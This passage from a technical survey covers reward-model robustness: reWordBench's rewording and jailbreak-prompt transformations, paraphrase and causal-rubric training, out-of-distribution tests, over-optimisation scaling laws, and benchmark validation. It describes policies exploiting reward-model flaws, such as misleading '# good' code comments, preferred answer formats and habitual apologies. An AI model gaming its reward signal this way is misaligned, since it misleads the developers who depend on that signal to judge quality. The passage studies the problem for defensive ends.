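Even a harmless change can fairly lower an answer's score, so Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, mainly test whether the ranking stays the same:

$$\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_c)>r(x,y_r)\big]=\mathbf{1}\big[r(\tilde x,\tilde y_c)>r(\tilde x,\tilde y_r)\big]$$

where the tilde marks the changed text. Comparing rankings also avoids a problem of scale, since a shift of two points may be large for one reward model and trivial for another.

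Comparing rankings doesn't detect score changes that leave the verdict the same. Some of the edits in reWordBench barely affected accuracy but changed the scores a lot. This could matter in RLHF, where the policy learns from the scores themselves, so Wu and colleagues treat the accuracy drop as a lower bound on the harm.

### The 28 transformations in reWordBench

reWordBench applies 28 transformations to RewardBench items. They fall into three groups:

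- Nine use fixed templates. Some add quotation marks, a random web address or a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true". Others put a copy of the chosen answer next to the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, or encode the prompt by shifting every letter along the alphabet.
- Ten imitate natural noise. They include paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, typos, and letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets.
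- Nine apply to one domain: four to Python code, one to maths and four to safety. The safety ones add known jailbreak prompts to the requests, with effects that range from none to severe depending on the reward model.

Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar and three generative models that were among the leaders on RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for one model of each type. The starting accuracy varies because each change applies to a different set of items.

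| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Prompt encoded by shifting letters 13 places | 91% → 66% | 95% → 86% |
| Comment "# bad" in both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
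| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Other program pasted in after the end | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

Typos barely lowered accuracy, but paraphrases lowered it by 16 and 10 points for these models. In the code tests, the "# bad" comments had no effect when both programs had them, but when the comments contradicted the code, both models did worse than guessing. In the last row, the pasted code never runs because it comes after the program has returned its result, yet the scalar model still preferred the broken program 85% of the time.

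The changes also altered the models' ranking. The scalar model with the best accuracy on the original items lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations. QRM-Llama3.1-8B became more accurate after 15 of them. Adding "# bad" to both programs raised its accuracy from 70% to 91%, but this gain is still a sign of instability because at least a fifth of its verdicts changed.

The published version by Wu and colleagues adds GPT-4o to the comparison. Even so, the results describe models from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less stable.

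### The answer format in the maths items

RewardBench's maths items contain an accidental clue. Every chosen solution puts its final answer in the typesetting command \boxed{}, while every rejected solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could get all of these items right by favouring \boxed{}.

Wu and colleagues tested this by swapping the two formats while keeping the mathematics the same. A model that judged only the mathematics would have kept its accuracy, but Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from above 95% to 73%.

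For a rough estimate, suppose the format decided the verdict on some items and had no effect on the rest. The drop then implies that the format decided about 22% of items. That leaves 78 of every 100 items, and the model was right on 73 of them, or 94%. It was therefore not relying on the box alone, but the 94% may still overstate how well it judges solutions, because the swap doesn't remove the other differences in style between the human and GPT-4 solutions.

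This was the largest drop among the ten models. The other nine ranged from a 1-point gain, for InternLM2-20B-Reward, to a 19-point loss, and the average loss for all ten was about 10 points. After the swap, raw scores generally fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones, which supports the same explanation.

### Are the changes fair?

Users rarely make some of these transformations, such as encoding a prompt by shifting its letters, and a reward model that fails this test may simply be bad at decoding. As printed in the paper, the instructions for the version that shifts letters by two places mistakenly describe a shift of 13.

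Other changes can affect quality. In one of the paper's examples, conversion to speech and back turns the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Another transformation tells the model to ignore a copy of the chosen answer, so giving that answer could look like a failure to follow instructions. If a change reverses which answer is better on 3% of items, even a perfect reward model will show a 3-point drop in accuracy.

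Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the natural transformations don't perfectly preserve meaning, but they checked examples by hand and found them reasonable. They also note that both natural and adversarial changes cause large drops in accuracy, and that they didn't tailor any change to a particular reward model. Their more important argument is that RLHF trains a policy to exploit whatever the reward model overvalues, however unnatural it is.

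That argument is strong for features of the answer, because the policy controls them and could learn to add "# good" to its code or put every final answer in a box. It is weaker for encoded prompts, which the policy doesn't write. So for most purposes, the results for paraphrases, answer formats and misleading comments deserve more weight than an average over all 28 transformations.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) states that, for a fair test, a flipped verdict counts only if people would still prefer the same answer after the change. One of the paper's own tests shows how hard this is to guarantee. It adds a warning to a correct answer about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, saying the response may be harmful or misleading, and adds a note to the incorrect answer saying it is helpful and safe. Someone who knows the date will still prefer the correct answer,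 but the false warning makes that answer worse, and someone who doesn't know the date might reasonably trust the incorrect one.

### Loss of confidence without a flip

Rewording can weaken a preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measure this by converting the gap between the two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. They call this the model's confidence in the chosen answer, and compare it before and after each change. Here is an invented example:

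| Item | Original | Reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 2 | 75% | 55% | 20 |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 4 | 85% | 60% | 25 |
| 5 | 70% | 55% | 15 |

Every verdict is still correct, so accuracy does not drop, but confidence falls by an average of 15 points. If rewording made no systematic difference, each loss would be equally likely to be a gain of the same size. Five items allow 32 combinations of losses and gains, and only one is as bad as the observed result, so the probability of getting a result this bad by chance is 1/32, or about 3%. With more items, the tester samples the combinations at random.

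Zang and colleagues also calculate an effect size, the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, this is 15/7.9, or 1.9. A reward model fails only if the result is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin set in advance. They apply the test to ten kinds of change and correct for the number of tests.

The effect size depends on how uniform the loss is as well as how large. If three items lost 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points of confidence, the effect size would be 11, although the loss hardly matters. A report should therefore give the average loss in points too. The method also assumes that score gaps translate into meaningful probabilities, which isn't true of every scalar model.

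### Training on paraphrases

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the answers in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate individual answers. For an answer $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, training minimises

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

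The first term pulls the score towards the human rating, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. Suppose the rating is 4, the original scores 3.8 and the paraphrase scores 3.3. The first term is 0.04. With $\alpha=10$, the value used in the main experiments, the second is 2.5, so training will mostly reduce the gap.

The next table compares this model with one trained in the standard way. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on the original items and on the changed ones.

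| RewardBench section | Standard training | Drop | Paraphrase penalty | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, with 4.3 points coming from better accuracy on the changed items and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the drop shrank even though the new model was less accurate on both versions. A smaller drop is therefore not always an improvement, so a tester should also compare accuracy on the changed items.

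Wu and colleagues think that second figure is the better measure of quality, since a model that had memorised RewardBench could score 100% on the originals and fail everywhere else. Accidental clues may have accounted for some of the lost accuracy, but the experiment can't show how much.

The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On Chat, the drop for all other transformations fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less, leaving an overall drop of 12.2 points on Chat.

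A stronger penalty generally makes a reward model more stable but somewhat less accurate on the original inputs. Wu and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ on the transformation that puts a copy of the chosen answer before the prompt. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. With $\alpha=10$ it fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with $\alpha=20$ from 80.2% to 72.0%.

### Verdicts that should change

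A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have no paraphrase penalty, but it would be useless. A benchmark that tests stability therefore also needs a sensitivity test, which checks that the verdict changes when the meaning does.

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests reward models on pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Given one prompt and both answers, the reward model should prefer the answer that belongs to that prompt. Encoding the prompt would not change the verdicts of a model that ignored it, but that model would score only about 50% on this test.

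Reward models built on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% accuracy across four datasets, while people reached 82.8%. The human figure comes from majority votes by three of the researchers on 100 items. In a second version, the model scores one answer with each of the two prompts and should score the matching pair higher. Accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 81.7% for people. This version is less fair to scalar models, because Bradley-Terry training lets a model add any constant to all its scores for a prompt.

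The same models averaged 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from these datasets, so the problem was hard to see from ordinary ranking accuracy. When Shen and colleagues trained on contrasting prompts, accuracy on the first version of the sensitivity test rose to 64.2%, but ordinary accuracy rose by only 1 point. Newer models probably do much better. The median score is 94% on RewardBench 2's Focus subset, which also uses answers to altered prompts.

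### Training for both

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train for stability and sensitivity together. They object that a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's content, and that paraphrases don't cover the variety of styles a reward model will meet. Their method, Crome, creates two kinds of training pair:

- For sensitivity, a language model names five qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
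- For stability, two answers appear with an unrelated prompt. Neither is relevant, so the reward model learns to score them equally, whatever their length or style.

For the second kind, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. It is lowest when the gap is zero. Training keeps only the new pairs on which a standard reward model is wrong or unsure.

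The results below are for pairwise models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs with answers taken from other prompts. The last column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for training.

| Training | reWordBench | RewardBench | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| RRM | 64.7% | 82.5% | 75.2% |
| Crome | 72.7% | 87.8% | 74.0% |

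Crome did best on 21 of 23 transformations. It also raised accuracy on RewardBench, unlike the paraphrase penalty, with only a slight loss on UltraFeedback. Some of the gain probably comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the new answers. When Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead, Crome's accuracy on reWordBench was 67.9%, so its lead over RRM shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2.

These scores aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who didn't release their test data. Srivastava and colleagues therefore rebuilt the data from the paper's description, using different models for paraphrasing, translation and speech.

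### Searching for a rewording that fails

Several methods from 2026 search for changes that defeat a particular reward model, instead of applying a fixed list of changes. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the search finds the words that most affect each answer's score, GPT-4o replaces them with words of similar meaning, and the process repeats until the verdict flips. This shows that a damaging paraphrase exists, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip the verdict, so the search's success rate shouldn't be read as a drop in accuracy.

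The same study corrects reward models without retraining them, using a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress the internal features that the altered inputs activate most strongly. This greatly reduced wrong verdicts on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) retrains the model instead. It uses the reward model's own scores to search for answers the model misjudges, then trains the model on a small set of these failures. This improved robustness by 35 to 45% on average without reducing accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

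A reward model can pass such a test only because the search tried too few rewordings. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a defence that looked fairly strong under a standard search but weakened significantly when the search tried more variants. Anyone who reports such a result should therefore state how many rewordings the search tried for each item.

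## Testing on answers unlike the training data

Besides reworded versions of familiar answers, a reward model in use has to score answers whose content is unlike anything in its training data. This is unavoidable in RLHF because the policy keeps changing while the reward model usually stays fixed. Testers therefore want to know how much accuracy the reward model loses on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) material, and what kind of unfamiliarity causes the loss.

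### Four kinds of shift

| What changes | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts scores summaries of news articles | Change the prompts, but keep the same policy and labellers |
| Policy | A reward model trained on answers from 2024 models scores a 2026 model's answers | Keep the prompts, have the new policy answer them, and label the new answers |
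| Domain | A reward model trained on chat scores legal advice | Leave a whole subject out of the training data, then compare with a reward model that trained on it |
| Optimisation | A policy has spent thousands of steps raising this reward model's score | Produce answers by best-of-N or RLHF with this reward model, then check them with independent labels |

These shifts overlap in practice. A new domain brings new prompts and answers, and often different criteria for judging which answer is better. Optimisation also moves the answers towards whatever the reward model overrates.

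### A grid of familiar and unfamiliar text

To separate the effect of new prompts from that of new answers, a tester can build four sets of pairs:

1. Familiar prompts with familiar answers, such as pairs held out from the reward model's training data.
2. Familiar prompts with answers from a policy that contributed nothing to the training data.
3. New prompts answered by the policies that wrote the training answers.
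4. New prompts answered by the new policy.

The same people or the same checker should label all four sets. Otherwise, a change in the labels could look like a change in the reward model's accuracy.

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested a small public reward model on summaries that people had compared. The original text was in English, like the training data. To make unfamiliar text, they machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish or German.

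| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on unfamiliar answers but by only 2.0 points on unfamiliar prompts. Translation is useful for this test because the original labels should still mostly apply, although a poor translation can spoil a good summary. But it tests only a change of language, and the results come from one reward model and one task.

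Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs should get 80 right. LeVine and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry probability of the higher-scoring answer as the confidence, grouped the pairs by confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the calibration error. That gives 86.8% on familiar text and 85.7% with unfamiliar answers. Confidence would have fallen by about 1 point while accuracy fell by almost 7, so someone looking only at the confidence scores would have had little sign that the model's judgments had become less reliable.

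In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed many, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it is right half the time and 50% confident. LeVine and colleagues also acknowledge that the original labels may no longer apply to badly damaged answers.

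Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. A small drop in accuracy on new prompts can therefore mean either that a reward model generalises well or that its scores depend little on the prompt. A sensitivity test with contrasting prompts can distinguish the two.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone, using

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

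which is high when both answers score low. The area under the ROC curve was 73% for unfamiliar answers, 63% for unfamiliar prompts and 77% when both were unfamiliar, compared with 50% for guessing. But this measure also depends on the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt, so a prompt could look unfamiliar only because its constant is low.

### Implicit rewards from DPO

A DPO model's implicit reward and a scalar reward model may not generalise equally well, even when trained on the same preference pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of model on each of three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

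Averaged over the nine combinations, the scalar models and the implicit rewards both scored about 76.6% on familiar data. On the unfamiliar datasets, the scalar models averaged 66.3% and the implicit rewards 63.5%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit rewards trailed by at most 7 points. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data would not have revealed this difference.

They also tested two of the shifts separately. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had labelled. To test new answers, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets, and had two versions of Llama 3 8B answer them. GPT-4 labelled these answers using the dataset's original procedure. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

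The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter policy write new answers, used one of the two reward models to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the scalar model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement had already suggested a similar weakness, reporting that DPO models generalised poorly to the older preference datasets and varied more in performance. Those were public models with different training data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of DPO. Lin and colleagues got mixed results on RewardBench with the 2-billion-parameter models. The scalar model led by 6 to 7 points after training on two of the datasets, but the implicit reward led by 4 points after training on the third.

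### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

A lower score on an unfamiliar dataset doesn't prove that unfamiliarity is the cause. The new pairs may be harder, or their labels may contain more errors. Lin and colleagues' results for the 2-billion-parameter scalar models show how to check:

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
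| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback does as well on Arena, a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, as the model trained on Arena votes. It scores 3.3 points lower on Arena than on UltraFeedback, probably because Arena's pairs are harder or its labels noisier. UltraFeedback is about 15 times as large as Arena, though, and the extra data may make up for some unfamiliarity with Arena's answers.

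On HH-RLHF, the same model scores 12.4 points below the one trained on that dataset. This is better evidence of a failure to generalise, but it isn't conclusive, because HH-RLHF's labels cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness and the model may have learned different criteria for a good answer.

A tester should therefore compare reward models on the same test set, by reading down a column of this table rather than across a row. When no reward model has trained on the unfamiliar material, how often people agree on its labels gives a rough idea of how much of the drop comes from noise.

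### New domains and new policies

Test sets presented as unfamiliar can still come from the same domain as the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on solutions to problems from two maths collections and uses five other collections, also of maths problems, as unfamiliar tests. Its dialogue test is broader, since the training data are HH-RLHF's conversations and the unfamiliar sets include Reddit answers and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

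*Generalization Analogies* (2023), an earlier attempt to cover many shifts at once, describes 69 of them. Some are extreme changes of subject, and others probe for a particular failure. Reward models built on LLaMA did remarkably well on the extreme changes. One explanation is that they tended to score text higher when it was predictable to a language model, and good answers are often predictable too. The probes exposed the weakness of this shortcut. For example, reward models often failed when the prompt offered "$100" for a wrong answer. A high score on a new domain can therefore come from a shortcut that happens to work there, so a domain test needs some items on which the obvious shortcuts fail.

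In a later survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues conclude that many, especially scalar ones, still lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

The clearest recent experiment on new policies tested a reward model on agents rather than chat answers. Agents are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a reward model, Precog-RM, to predict whether an agent succeeded, based on a record of its actions and their results. The three benchmarks covered customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis, and three policies attempted each task repeatedly. For each new task, Precog-RM received a few labelled attempts, usually four successes and four failures, and judged the others by their similarity to these.

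All the tests below use tasks that were absent from training. The score is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Policies in the training data | Policy under test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One | Not in the training data | 0.795 |
| Two | Not in the training data | 0.835 |
| One | The same policy | 0.858 |

Adding a second policy closed more than half of the gap between unfamiliar and familiar policies. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the variety of policies alone, because all three policies attempted the same tasks. But the larger pool also contained more attempts, which may have contributed.

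On a benchmark absent from training, Precog-RM did no better than an untrained version of itself, and adding a second benchmark to the training data didn't help. So a reward model can transfer to new tasks and new policies within one kind of work and still fail on another kind. Chat reward models may behave differently, since they don't usually see labelled examples for each new prompt, but they could be tested the same way, by training on answers from one policy, then two, and testing each time on a policy that was left out.

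### How optimisation finds the reward model's errors

Two reward models can agree on answers similar to their training data but disagree on those a trained policy writes. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* found large disagreements of this kind between models with similar accuracy on familiar data. The differences depended heavily on the pretraining random seed, which a developer would not expect to matter, and they carried over to policies trained with these reward models.

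RLHF pushes the policy towards answers that its reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. This error may barely lower the reward model's score on a benchmark where few answers contain apologies. During RLHF, however, the policy can learn to apologise in every answer, and the reward model then has to score a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

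Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects quality. Collecting human labels at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compares pairs of answers. Its score counts as true quality.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on these comparisons.
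3. A policy is optimised against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

The proxy's score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

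$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both coefficients vary with the method and the reward model.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. The next table uses the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$:

| N | KL divergence | $d$ | True quality |
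|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2$, or about 147 answers. At 60,000 answers, a third of that peak gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted new results with 60,000.

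They attribute most of the decline to unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model was never trained on one that was too long, so its score keeps rising after extra length stops helping.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than guessing. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal values of $d$ don't mean equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the best trade-off between distance and quality, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

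Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers should also help. If a developer does this $k$ times, at equal distances along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

$$\beta d\log k$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining, which the experiments didn't test. The curves also don't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want, because the gold model is itself a reward model.

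### How much optimisation the training data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons in the training data, the possible improvement in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;d^2\}}$$

Optimisation can be modelled as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The expected maximum of $m$ draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m}$, and $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. Further optimisation helps while the distance $d$ the policy has moved is small enough that $d^2$ is below $\log M$. Once $d^2$ exceeds $\log M$, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimisation risks lowering quality.

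To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Both fit much better than a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$, which explained 80.3%.

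More data of the same kind helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The study used a gold model rather than human preferences, and it approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Judging benchmarks by over-optimisation

If over-optimisation is the danger, a good benchmark should give low scores to the reward models that suffer from it most. Kim, Kang and colleagues tested 16 benchmark designs for this, using 14 public reward models and maths problems, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025).

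For each reward model, they ran best-of-N with up to 1,024 answers and fitted two curves: $g$ for the reward model's own score and $f$ for true quality, which in one version was the share of correct answers. Their measure of over-optimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

$$\gamma=\frac{\int|f-g|}{\int f}$$

A value of zero means the two curves match. The next table shows how well some designs predicted $\gamma$ for one of the two policies. An $r^2$ of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

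| Correct answers in each item | Wrong answers in each item | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.41 |
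| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 0.94 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.94 |

The top row uses the design of RewardBench's maths items, where human solutions are noticeably shorter than machine-written ones, averaging 219 tokens against 407. The fourth row resembles RM-Bench. Answers from many models were more informative than one answer written in several styles, probably because they contain more kinds of error.

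The figures are high partly because Kim and colleagues built their test items from the same 500 maths problems on which they measured $\gamma$. The items could therefore predict over-optimisation on those problems better than on new ones. The study also covers only maths, where correctness is clear.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to predict $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for the results of reinforcement learning, while another design reached 0.83 for those results. With 14 reward models, that gap could easily be chance, but the warning is sensible because $\gamma$ is based on best-of-N, which is only one way of using a reward model. Measuring $\gamma$ directly also requires scoring more than 500,000 answers per reward model.

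### What a fixed set of answers can show

A fixed benchmark has no answers that are unfamiliar to every reward model. The GPT-4o answers in RM-Bench are new to a reward model trained only on human-written text, but familiar to one trained on GPT-4o's output. The same score may therefore reflect memory for a familiar style in one reward model and generalisation in another. Telling these apart requires knowing which policies' answers and which subjects were in each reward model's training data. Developers don't always publish this, and the underlying language model's pretraining data is usually secret.

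A fixed benchmark also can't contain the answers a policy will find by optimising against a particular reward model, because these differ between reward models. The closest substitute is a large pool of answers to each prompt, such as PPE's 32. Picking the best of 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with 5.9 for the 1,024 answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A reward model that looks safe at the lower divergence can still fail at the higher one. To test for stronger optimisation, a benchmark has to supply the prompts, a starting policy, the amount of optimisation and an independent way to grade the results, instead of a fixed list of answers.

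A benchmark's fixed answers also become less like the answers reward models will have to score over time. Many of RewardBench's easiest chat pairs compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, and developers in 2026 wouldn't train a policy that writes like Alpaca. Answers from older models are also now common in public preference datasets, so newer reward models are more likely to have trained on text similar to the benchmark's.

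Collecting new answers slows a benchmark's aging. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* notes that PPE's developers can collect human votes again at any time to reflect newer models and changes in taste. For automatically checked items, a tester can keep the prompts and have current policies answer them again.

Scores on the old and new answers aren't directly comparable, because stronger policies may make subtler mistakes. The tester should run the same reward models on both sets. If every model's score drops by about 8 points, the new set is probably just harder. If one model's score drops by 15 points while the others drop by 5, that model probably depended more on features of the old answers.

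## Checking whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness

A benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model if the reward models that score higher on it lead to better answers in practice. Only a few studies have checked this, because it takes far more work than running the benchmark. Their results differ sharply between best-of-N sampling and RLHF.

### How to validate a benchmark

1. Choose a varied set of reward models and run the benchmark on all of them.
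2. Give each one the same job, with the same starting policy, prompts and training settings.
3. Grade the resulting answers with a measure that doesn't depend on any of the reward models, such as human votes or automatic tests. Grade the starting policy too.
4. Calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the grades.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation $r$. It is 1 if the grades rise in a straight line with the scores, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if the grades fall in a straight line. The Spearman correlation does the same for ranks. With $n$ independent reward models, an approximate 95% range for the true Pearson correlation is

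$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\Big)$$

With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.95. The plausible range is much narrower, 0.82 to 0.91, for a correlation of 0.87 measured across 113 reward models.

PPE and RewardBench 2 report the two largest checks of whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness. RM-Bench and Personalized RewardBench also report correlations between benchmark scores and policy results, although some of RM-Bench's safety prompts also appear in the test used to grade the policies.

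### PPE's training experiment

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose popular, recent models with high RewardBench scores, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected answer came from a random position in the ranking, the same for every reward model. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs.

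Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine trained policies and three untrained models. Each rating in the table has a margin of error of about 10 points. The last column gives the reward model's average accuracy on PPE's automatically checked pairs.

| Reward model | Rating of the trained policy | Accuracy on checked pairs |
|---|---|---|
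| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| *None (the untrained policy)* | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

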